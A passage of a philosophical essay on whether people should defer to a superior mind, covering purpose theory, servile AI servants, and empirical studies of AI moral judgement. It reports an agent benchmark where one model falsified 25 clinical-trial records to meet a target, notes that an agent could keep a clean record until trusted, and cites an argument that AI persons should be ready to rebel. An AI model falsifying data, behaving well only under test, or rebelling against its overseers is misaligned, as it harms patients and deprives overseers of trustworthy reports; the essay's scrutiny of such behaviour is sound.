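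- *Scale.* God might give us a part in a plan that spans the universe. But people who could travel at nearly the speed of light could carry out an enormous plan of their own.
- *Morality.* God might be the source of right and wrong. But many philosophers think morality could be part of the natural world.

Greater power, knowledge and goodness do not help much either, because humans already have some of each. Metz therefore suggests that God would have to be unique in kind, for instance by being outside time, unchangeable, and without parts or limits. Perhaps a life could gain meaning by being directed towards such a being.

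However, it is hard to see how such a being could have purposes, because adopting a goal, creating a world to achieve it and responding to people's choices all seem to take time and involve change. So a God special enough to be the only source of meaning could not assign purposes. Metz tentatively concludes that believers should look for meaning in worshipping God or being united with him instead.

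Jacob Affolter replied that Metz had misread the relevant sense of "purpose", and that a timeless God could assign the right kind. Metz answered in *God's purpose as irrelevant to life's meaning* (2007), and Poettcker has since defended the theory against Metz in *Defending the Purpose Theory of Meaning in Life*. Whoever is right about God, a superintelligence or distant civilisation exists in time, changes and has parts. By Metz's standard, it differs from the villagers only in degree, so it could not be the only source of meaning in their lives.

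The argument for adopting the agent's goals doesn't need such a strong claim, though, because serving the agent might be one source of meaning among many. Metz says that very few naturalists, who think life can be meaningful without God, would deny that a relationship with God would add meaning if God existed. But Metz (2020) notes in *Life, meaning of* that bolder naturalists suggest God might undercut the independence that real meaning requires. And if there are many sources of meaning, a villager who already finds plenty in teaching children has much less need for the agent's plan.

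### Wolf on projects of worth

Some philosophers who think the universe is indifferent to us have advocated suicide, defiance or irony. Wolf (1998), in *Life, meaning of*, adds that one may instead look for meaning in something other than cosmic significance. In other works, she argues that meaning comes from active engagement in projects that a person cares about and that are worth caring about.

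On Wolf's account, a meaningful life requires both caring about what you do and doing something worthwhile. The philosopher Richard Taylor imagined that the gods, having condemned Sisyphus to roll a stone up a hill for ever, took pity on him and made him love rolling stones. On Wolf's account he would be happier, but his life would still lack meaning because the work is pointless. A conscript who does vital work but longs to be elsewhere has the opposite problem.

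Serving a superior agent could meet both conditions. If the agent were trying to cure a disease, a villager who joined in and came to love the work might well have a more meaningful life than she had as a farmer. But her life would be meaningful because of the cure and her devotion to it. She could have got the same meaning from working with a country doctor who was as likely to find the cure.

Wolf's account also makes it harder to get from a reason to seek meaning to a reason to adopt a particular goal. The villager can't come to care about an empty valley just because caring about it would give her life meaning. That would be the wrong kind of reason, like being paid to believe that the slope is safe. She has to see something good about the valley being empty. The agent may be able to show her what is good about it, particularly if it is a better judge of which projects are worthwhile,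 but until it does, she has at most a reason to listen to the agent.

### A purpose that has nothing to do with us

So far the villagers have had a part in the agent's plan. Tim Mulgan's *Purpose in the Universe* (2015) defends *ananthropocentric purposivism*, the view that the universe has a purpose but humans are irrelevant to it. Mulgan uses traditional arguments for theism to support a cosmic purpose, and atheists' arguments, such as those from evil and the vast scale of the universe, to argue that this purpose is not centred on humans.

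Mulgan applies a similar thought to machines in the Oxford University Press blog post *What might superintelligences value?*. Superintelligences trying to understand the universe might discover a God or a cosmic purpose, which might change what they want. The God they found might have no interest in humans, and even machines designed to be friendly might realise "that we do not matter at all" and reluctantly set us aside.

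According to purpose theory, the villagers have no role in such a universe, because nobody has assigned them one. They could still try to help from outside. Mulgan thinks that such a cosmic purpose can support a demanding human morality based on objective values. On Wolf's account, people who devoted themselves to those values could live meaningful lives. But they could not think that the universe needed them, and being needed is a large part of what Tolstoy and the villagers hoped for.

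### Contented servility

A person can be happy serving someone else and still seem to have gone wrong. In *Servility and Self-Respect* (1973), Thomas Hill describes a deferential wife who is utterly devoted to serving her husband. *Against Willing Servitude* (Bales, 2024) recounts that she buys the clothes he prefers, invites the guests he wants and makes love when he is in the mood. Hill objects to her failure to appreciate that she is her husband's moral equal, not to service as such. A wife who often gave way out of love, knowing that her wishes mattered as much as his, would not be servile in this sense.

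The same distinction applies to the villagers. One might say, "I have every right to stay, but your plan is splendid and I want to help." Another might leave because she thinks the wishes of someone so stupid and short-lived could not matter beside the agent's. Both would leave, but only the second would be servile, because she treats a difference in ability as a difference in moral standing. A believer could reply that God really is above her in standing, so it is no mistake to treat him that way. That reply does not extend to an agent that has shown only that it is capable.

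### Servants who want to serve

In the debate about artificial servants, humans set the goals. Petersen (2007), in *The ethics of robot servitude*, argues that it could be permissible to build intelligent robots that want to do jobs people dislike. He compares them to retrievers, which are bred to love fetching. If a retriever became much more intelligent and still loved to fetch, letting it fetch would not obviously be wrong. Engineers might likewise build a robot that enjoyed the smell of clean laundry as intensely as humans enjoy sex, and so wanted to do people's washing.

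Petersen grants that such robots could be persons and that it is wrong to enslave any person. He argues that his robots are not slaves, because they do what they want. He offers Kantians a dilemma. If the robot is capable of autonomy, laundry is one of its own permissible ends, and we respect the robot by letting it pursue that end. If it is not, we wrong it no more than we wrong a washing machine.

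The harder objection is that a life of laundry leaves out friendship, art and philosophy. Petersen agrees that it would be wrong to take an existing person who could have enjoyed these things and alter her so that she wanted only to wash clothes. But the robot wants to do laundry from the start, so no earlier self has lost anything. The engineers have only added a contented life to the world, and it is hard to say why that makes it worse.

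Bales disagrees, even about servants that are happy, never act immorally and are free to leave. He imagines servants whose only desires concern serving, so that they want to cook only because some human wants to eat. He thinks such beings hardly govern themselves. He also thinks their makers fail to respect their agency by directing it at the makers' own wishes. Bales compares the servants to Beth, an easy-going academic in an example by Alfred Mele. Beth's dean hypnotises her to be as industrious as her colleague Ann. Afterwards the two have much the same psychology, but only Ann seems autonomous, because of how each acquired it.

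Petersen could answer that the dean overrode Beth's earlier self, whereas the robot had no earlier self to override. Bales thinks the way a being is created can wrong it, even if it would not otherwise have existed. He cites Gregory Kavka's case of a couple who have a child solely to sell it into slavery, which seems wrong even if the child's life is better than no life. The case shows that creating a life worth living can still be wrong, but it does not settle the dispute, because a slave child would presumably hate being a slave.

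In *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, Schwitzgebel and Garza propose that any AI deserving as much moral consideration as a human should have self-respect and the freedom to explore values other than those its designers might impose. They worry especially about AIs built to sacrifice themselves cheerfully for their creators. Schwitzgebel's later draft, *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They're Happy)* (2025), argues that self-respecting persons should be ready to rebel if others oppress them badly enough. Chomanski thinks that making humanlike AI servants may well be immoral, but that criminal law should not prohibit it, except perhaps when the servants are extremely servile.

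These disputes let people test purpose theory from the superior's position. If a superior's purpose were enough to give a subordinate's life meaning, a laundry robot's life would be meaningful because humans wanted clean shirts, which is hard to believe. Even Petersen relies on what the robot wants, not on how important its owner's wants are. He adds that a robot might reason its way out of its love of laundry, as priests have given up sex, and that forcing it to keep washing would then be slavery. So Petersen and his critics agree that a maker's purpose does not oblige the created being to keep serving.

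Anyone who accepts this about robots needs a reason to think differently about simulators and the people they simulate. A simulator's greater intelligence is not such a reason, since humans could be far cleverer than a laundry robot and still have no right to keep it doing laundry. Bales doubts that a creator god would impair his autonomy just by designing him. He suspects that a maker can preserve the autonomy of those it makes by choosing their goals with their flourishing in mind and leaving them plenty of freedom to decide how to pursue it. Beings made this way could consider their maker's plan and reject it.

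### A duty, or a reason to volunteer

If the agent's plan is excellent, it asks politely, and a villager would find great meaning in helping, she has a good reason to join. If she stays at home and is bored for the rest of her life, she may have made a sad mistake, but it doesn't follow that she has wronged the agent. She is like Darwall in this respect when he spends his pension money on a boat.

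Perhaps people have a duty to themselves not to waste their lives, as Kant thought they had a duty to develop their talents. But a woman asked to serve the agent could fulfil that duty by teaching, farming well or bringing up children instead. If the agent's plan would save a town from plague and nobody else could do her part, she might well have a duty to help. She would owe that duty to the people of the town, even if the work gave her life no meaning.

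Volunteering can create duties too. Murphy thought submission to God did so in a similar way. If she promises the agent that she will carry medicine over the pass, and the sick are counting on her, she can't turn back halfway because the work no longer feels meaningful. But her promise does not oblige her to carry poison if the agent changes its plan, nor does it bind a neighbour who wished her luck but promised nothing.

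## Whether more capable minds judge better, and whether weaker ones could tell

A villager who promises to carry medicine over the pass may be unable to tell whether the agent has handed her medicine or poison, so she has to trust both its knowledge and its intentions. Many arguments for deferring to a superior agent assume that greater ability brings better moral judgement, or at least that people could recognise an agent with better judgement. Researchers have some evidence on both points, but nobody has been able to study an agent as far above humans as the one in the valley.

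### Ethics professors

If skill at moral reasoning improved people's conduct, those who reason about morality for a living should behave better than their colleagues. Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014), in *The Behavior of Ethicists*, looked for such a difference on 18 measures and found almost none. When they sent professors emails that appeared to come from undergraduates, ethicists answered 62%, other philosophers 59%, and professors in other fields 58%. Audiences at ethics talks left their cups behind about as often as audiences at other philosophy talks. Ethicists voted as often as everyone else. Among philosophy books taken from leading academic libraries, 8.5% of those on ethics were missing or more than a year overdue, compared with 5.7% of the others.

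Schwitzgebel and Rust then combined 17 of the measures. Ethicists broke the relevant norm in 20.8% of 8,477 observations, and other philosophers in 21.1% of 9,568. The measures are mixed, and some of the norms are debatable, but with this many observations a large difference would probably have shown up.

*The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2014) surveyed 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors from other departments. Sixty percent of the ethicists said that regularly eating the meat of mammals was morally bad, compared with 19% of the professors outside philosophy. Yet 37% of the ethicists had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, compared with 45% of the professors outside philosophy and 33% of the other philosophers. Overall, the ethicists were about as likely as the others to live up to their stated views.

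Rust and Schwitzgebel (2013), in *The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Power of Reason*, take such results as a challenge to the idea that explicit reasoning has much power over moral behaviour. This is a fair challenge, but the studies compared different people at one time, so they cannot show how studying ethics affects people. Perhaps the subject attracts people who find it hard to behave well and brings them up to the average. Ethicists are also probably no cleverer than logicians, so the comparison concerns moral expertise rather than general intelligence. The villagers would most like to know whether ethicists are better at resisting false authority, which Schwitzgebel and Rust did not examine.

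### Advice that people rate highly

Another test is to compare a human expert's moral advice with that of large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) took 20 dilemmas from The Ethicist, a New York Times column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. They showed GPT-4 one of his replies as an example of style and asked it to answer the same dilemmas. In a pilot study, people who did not know which answer was whose found the model's more useful 57% of the time. A small panel of academics and clergy with expertise in ethics chose the model's answer 55.5% of the time, which is too close to half to show a clear preference.

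According to Meincke and colleagues, Dillion and colleagues (2025) had already found that people rated moral advice from a later model, GPT-4o, above advice from both a representative sample of humans and the Ethicist. Some of the columns in that study may have appeared before the model finished training, so they might have been in its training data.

Such ratings measure persuasion as well as quality. Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that their participants were judging the writing and the substance together. The same problem affects *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), in which Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues asked 299 American adults to rate moral evaluations without telling them the source. The participants rated GPT-4's evaluations as more virtuous, intelligent and trustworthy than those written by undergraduates. *Stylistic Language Drives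 Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025) argues in response that the model's style explains its apparent superiority.

People's judgement of advice also depends on who they think wrote it. In the main study by Meincke and colleagues, with 642 people, participants preferred the model's answer in 53.7% of cases when the answers were unlabelled, and in 46.8% when the same answers carried labels. *A moral Turing test* similarly found that people agree more with a moral justification if they believe a human wrote it, regardless of who did, though the models it tested are now very old. If a label can shift people's judgement of advice about an unfaithful husband, the villagers should be wary of how they would react to a voice from the sky.

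A reader may also find an answer wise without realising that rewording the letter would have changed it. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports on a study in which models preferred inaction even more than people do and, unlike people, systematically favoured either "yes" or "no". So a villager who asked "Should I stay?" might get advice that conflicted with the answer to "Should I leave?", and she would find this out only by asking both questions.

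### Whether larger models judge better

*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) provides the best evidence that capability helps. The Moral Machine is a set of dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. Larger models give answers closer to those most humans give, and the distance is proportional to model size raised to the power −0.10. A model ten times larger is therefore about 21% closer, and halving the distance takes a model about 1,000 times larger.

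A system can match human opinion closely and still be wrong. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) points out that a system that perfectly predicted people's answers to mathematical questions would reproduce their mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller. An agent with better moral judgement than ours would have to disagree with us sometimes, and if we measured its judgement by closeness to human opinion, every disagreement would count against it.

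*MoReBench* (2025) assesses how models reason about moral problems as well as what they conclude. Models' scores on it correlated only weakly (between −0.115 and 0.429) with their scores for mathematics, programming, general reasoning and popularity with users. Even the strongest of these correlations accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in scores. However, the comparison covered only leading models, and correlations tend to look weaker when all the models compared are good, so including much weaker models might reveal a closer connection.

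Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, asked nine models factual and moral questions with two possible answers, then told them, without giving a reason, that experts or most people favoured one answer. On factual questions, the models corrected 40.2% of their wrong answers when pressed toward the right one, and abandoned 31.8% of their right answers when pressed toward the wrong one. More capable models were better at resisting pressure toward wrong answers. On moral questions, the two figures were 36.8% and 37.1%, and capability made no detectable difference.

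This is weaker evidence than it may seem that moral judgement does not improve with general ability. Before any pressure, the models agreed with the benchmark's moral answers only 50.3% of the time, about what chance would produce. If their answers were unrelated to the benchmark's, pressure towards the benchmark's answers and pressure away from them would have much the same effect. The strongest model tested, GPT-4o, is also old by now. The study is better evidence that models give way to pressure on moral questions than that they do so regardless of what is right.

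Other researchers have found that trivial changes to a prompt can alter a model's moral judgement. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, got different answers when they relabelled the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", and concluded that earlier findings about models' moral preferences do not hold. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) identifies cases in which irrelevant context led models to behave immorally. Irrelevant details influence people too, but few would change their minds about whom a car should hit because the options were labelled differently.

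### What capable systems do under pressure

*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) warns that judging models only by what they write may be systematically misleading about what they can do, and asks whether their stated moral reasoning matches the actions they choose. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models on 40 tasks in which the easiest way to hit a target was to break an ethical, legal or safety rule. In one task, a model had to recruit at least 50 eligible patients for a clinical trial, but only 30 qualified. Another 25 had a laboratory result of 10.5, above the limit of 10. One model decided without any evidence that these were "data entry errors" and overwrote all 25 records with lower numbers.

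The rate of such violations ranged from zero in 80 runs for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20, and nine of the 12 models had a rate of 25% or more. Newer models were not reliably better. Of the nine product families that Li and colleagues could follow over time, five improved and four got worse. Size had no consistent effect. In one family the larger model broke the rules more often than the smaller one (36.2% of runs against 28.8%), and in another it broke them less often (28.8% against 43.8%).

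Models often judged their own behaviour unethical when they reviewed it afterwards. So the problem was at least partly in their conduct rather than their judgement, as with the ethicists who disapproved of eating meat but still ate it.

These results fit the orthogonality thesis, the view that intelligence can go with almost any goal. They do not prove it, because companies trained all these systems with particular behaviour in mind. But they do show that, among the minds people can currently examine, we can predict little about how a mind will behave from how capable it is.

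### Models that read about the cosmic host

If a sufficiently intelligent mind would see reason to follow the norms of Bostrom's cosmic host, we might hope to find the beginnings of this in today's models. A set of experiments from March 2026 comes closest to testing this. *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament*, the project's website, explains that the experimenter first set up a panel of six simulated delegates, including a Kantian, a consequentialist and one who spoke for the cosmic host. The delegates proposed changes to a draft constitution for a superintelligence, and a model combined their proposals into a single document. One version of the document gave 90% credence to the host, and another gave it 10%.

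The experimenter then gave various models 30 science-fiction and mythological dilemmas, usually running each one three times. The models had to choose between putting human welfare first, reducing suffering, and following cosmic norms. They answered both without a constitution and after reading one.

With the 90% constitution, Gemini 3 Pro's first choices for the cosmic answer rose from 18% to 35%. Claude Opus 4.6's rose by about 3 percentage points, or roughly three answers out of 90, and GPT-5.1 chose the cosmic answer less often than before. After reading the 10% version, Gemini 3 Pro moved about 15 points in the opposite direction.

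This pattern suggests differences in training and is no evidence that any model discovered a moral truth. The constitution contained no new evidence that a host exists, and it specified how much credence the models should give to one. If Gemini had recognised a good reason to follow cosmic norms, it is hard to see why models of comparable ability would have missed it when they read the same document. Yet Gemini's successor moved only 12 points. Claude's resistance doesn't show that there is no such reason, since its training may have made it favour human welfare whatever it read.

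Gemini 3 Pro's cosmic answers rose by about 25 points under a constitution that did not mention aliens or simulations and mainly asked models to choose policies that similar reasoners could all adopt. This was a larger rise than under the constitution that discussed a host, so the model may have been responding to an argument about cooperation and not merely to exotic vocabulary. But the constitution without a host also left out the other's strict priority on preventing suffering, which had been pulling some answers away from the cosmic option, and this omission may explain part of the difference.

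The experimenter gives other reasons for caution. The experiment had only three runs. Models wrote both the dilemmas and the constitutions, so the test may have measured how models react to science fiction written by other models. Reading a constitution also influences a model less than being trained on it. A useful check would be to give Gemini a document of the same length and style with a nonsensical argument and see whether its answers changed as much. More fundamentally, the experimenter admits it is unclear what good reasoning about such speculative questions would look like, so it would be hard to recognise in a more capable mind.

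### Kant and Kierkegaard on Abraham

Kant discusses the problem of recognising a superior in *The Conflict of the Faculties* (1798). He argues that nobody could recognise an infinite being through the senses, even if its voice rang down from the visible heavens. But a person can sometimes know that a voice is not God's, because it commands something plainly wrong. Kant says Abraham should have been surer that killing Isaac was wrong than that the voice was God's.

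Kant uses a similar argument in *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1793) against an inquisitor who believes that God wants him to put heretics to death. The inquisitor's belief rests only on old documents that other people wrote down and interpreted, and any of them might have made a mistake. He therefore risks doing a grave wrong because of a belief that could easily be false. The villagers would be in the same position if a priest or a company told them what the agent wanted.

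In *Fear and Trembling* (1843), published under the pseudonym Johannes de silentio, Kierkegaard reads the story differently. He contrasts Abraham with Agamemnon, who sacrifices his daughter so that the Greek fleet can sail. Agamemnon's people can understand his reason and weep with him, but Abraham has no such public reason and can't explain himself to anyone, not even Isaac. Abraham is a would-be murderer unless an individual's duty to God can suspend the ethical. Kierkegaard's narrator admires Abraham but says he can't understand him.

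Kierkegaard's narrator admits that nobody else could tell whether Abraham was right. He says that only the individual can decide whether he is a man of faith or is being led astray, and that a man of faith might look just like a tax collector. He also imagines someone who hears a sermon praising Abraham and goes home to kill his own son. The preacher, who was unmoved by his own sermon, angrily asks the man what devil has got into him and is pleased with how well he has spoken.

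This account doesn't help someone decide whether to obey, though it may be true to what faith demands. The man who heard the sermon might have felt as certain as Abraham did. The narrator's one test is that Abraham must love Isaac completely, since otherwise he is only another Cain. That would rule out a villager who welcomed the order to burn down her neighbour's house because she hated him, but it would not help a villager who was sincere and mistaken.

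Kant's advice has a weakness too. Plenty of slave owners were certain that they were entitled to their slaves, and on his advice they might have dismissed a voice that truthfully told them otherwise. The best reply is that a slave owner who wrongly obeyed a voice telling him to free people would lose some money, while a father who wrongly obeyed a voice telling him to kill his son would do far greater harm, both to himself and to his son. People therefore have reason to demand much less proof from a voice that tells them to stop hurting someone than from one that tells them to start.

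### Standards the superior rejects

Suppose the agent tells the villagers that their moral standards are badly mistaken. If they check this claim against those standards, they are relying on what is in dispute. They can learn only where the agent agrees with them, and can't tell whether its disagreements are insights or mistakes. But if they accept the claim because the agent made it, they are already trusting the judgement they wanted to check.

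The circularity is worst if the agent asks them to distrust *all* their judgements, since those include their judgement that the agent is worth listening to. If the agent makes a narrower criticism, such as that they undervalue people who live far away, they can set aside their feelings about distance and rely on the rest of what they believe.

They can also look for tests that do not assume the answer. If a merchant tells villagers that their weights are false and his are true, comparing the two sets would not show which set is true. But the villagers can test his balance without trusting any weights. They can put a sack of grain in one pan, add stones to the other until the pans are level, and then swap the grain and the stones. If the arms of the balance are unequal, one pan will now sink.

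The villagers could test the agent's moral judgements in a similar way, by swapping the parties. If it says that the strong may move the weak for the sake of a great plan, they can ask whether a still stronger being could move *it* for the sake of a greater one. They can also put the same case to it in different words, as researchers have done with language models. If its answers are inconsistent, the agent either has poor judgement or is not saying what it thinks. An agent that passes these tests may still be consistently wrong.

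### Impostors

Anyone who would benefit from being obeyed has a reason to pose as a superior mind. If people expect not to understand a wiser being's reasoning, and so treat their own confusion as a sign of its wisdom, an impostor can easily impress them with nonsense.

Even a good test is often not enough to deal with this. Suppose 50 genuine superiors and 1,000 impostors approach the village, and the villagers have a test that every genuine superior passes but only one in ten impostors does. Then 50 genuine superiors and 100 impostors pass, so a claimant that passes has only a one in three chance of being genuine. If those that passed took a second test, equally good and unrelated to the first, only 10 impostors would remain, and the chance would rise to 50 in 60, or about 83%. But if the same trick beats both tests, all 100 impostors pass again and the chance stays at one in three.

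Deuteronomy has two rules for judging prophets that suit this problem well. A prophet whose prediction fails has not spoken for God. But if a prophet's sign comes true and he then tells the people to follow other gods, they must not listen to him. A successful prediction shows some ability, but an impostor might have that ability too.

The villagers' one consolation is that an agent that could easily take the valley by force has less reason to deceive them than a con artist who depends on their cooperation. This wouldn't reassure them if the agent needed something they could only give willingly, such as worship, or was much weaker than it claimed.

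### Track records

The villagers can check some of what the agent says without being as clever as it is. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 can be hard, but anyone who can multiply can confirm that 83 and 97 work. Moral advice can sometimes be checked in the same way. If the agent says that ploughing the valley clogs the wells downstream, the villagers can go and look at the wells, and they may see that they have been harming people they never thought about.

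Other moral claims are much harder to check, such as the claim that the agent's plan matters more than the village. A long record of correct statements about wells would give that claim little support. If the weak correlations in *MoReBench* are any guide, excellence at checkable subjects does not guarantee excellence at moral ones. The agent might correctly predict that the villagers will agree with it in ten years, but if it is very good at persuasion, it could make that prediction come true by persuading them.

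Even a perfect record is limited evidence that an agent will follow the rules. Claude Opus 4.7 broke no rules in the 40 scenarios that Li and colleagues set, but they calculate that, at the usual 95% confidence level, it could still break them in up to 8.8% of such scenarios. By the same calculation, lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,700 scenarios without a violation. Both figures hold only if the agent behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. An agent that wanted the villagers' trust for some later purpose would have good reason to keep its record spotless until then.

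### Agreement among judges

Consulting several judges can help a lot if they make their mistakes independently. If three such judges are each right 80% of the time, the majority will be right 89.6% of the time. But if all three learned from the same teacher and make the same mistakes, consulting them is no better than consulting one.

AI systems trained on much the same text are poor approximations of independent judges. Kim and Flanigan looked separately at questions on which at least seven of the nine models had agreed before any pressure. When someone pushed them the other way, the models still abandoned 34.3% of the moral answers that matched the benchmark, so their agreement did not mean that they would keep their answers under pressure.

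Human experts are more varied, but they often disagree. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, an early attempt to automate the advice of a medical ethicist. MedEthEx needed one definite answer for each training case, so it could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed, and at best it could approximate the one who had trained it. If a superior agent's advisers all agreed, the agent might likewise have chosen them because they agreed.

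Disagreement can also be useful in itself. In the cosmic-host project, the experimenter had three models discuss the constitution that gave the host 10% credence. Gemini 3 Pro insisted that the figure in it was something closer to 90%, and in one run accused the others of hallucinating "a more comfortable document". The others corrected it by quoting the text. The experimenter could not reproduce this later, and it may have been a quirk of that version. Anyone listening could have settled the dispute by reading the document. A dispute about whether the host *deserved* obedience would have been harder to check, but a listener would still have learned that other models disagreed with the confident one, which is worth knowing before acting on its advice.

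### Small steps

When the villagers can't tell whether the agent is right, they can still choose acts they could undo. They might leave the valley for one season and see whether the agent keeps its promises. Burning the neighbour's house or killing Isaac would be irreversible.

Steps that look reversible may not stay reversible. If the villagers leave for a season every year, their terraces will crumble and their children may never learn to farm. The agent might also use each season to build something that makes it harder for them to return. So before they leave, they need to ask who could stop them from coming back.

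They could also give the agent's judgement a small weight at first and increase it as evidence accumulates. How quickly they increase it affects how much of their gains one betrayal could wipe out. Suppose they risk some of their grain on its advice each year, and gain as much as they risked whenever the advice is honest. If they risk one sack in the first year, two in the second and so on, then by the tenth year they will have gained 45 sacks and will be risking 10. If they double the amount every year instead, they will have gained 511 sacks and will be risking 512, so one betrayal would wipe out all their gains.

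The slower rule ensures that the villagers could survive finding out that the agent is dishonest, but it doesn't make the agent honest. The rule therefore can't cover decisions that would risk everything at once, such as giving the agent permanent control of the valley, because good harvests, however many, wouldn't test on a small scale how it would use that control.
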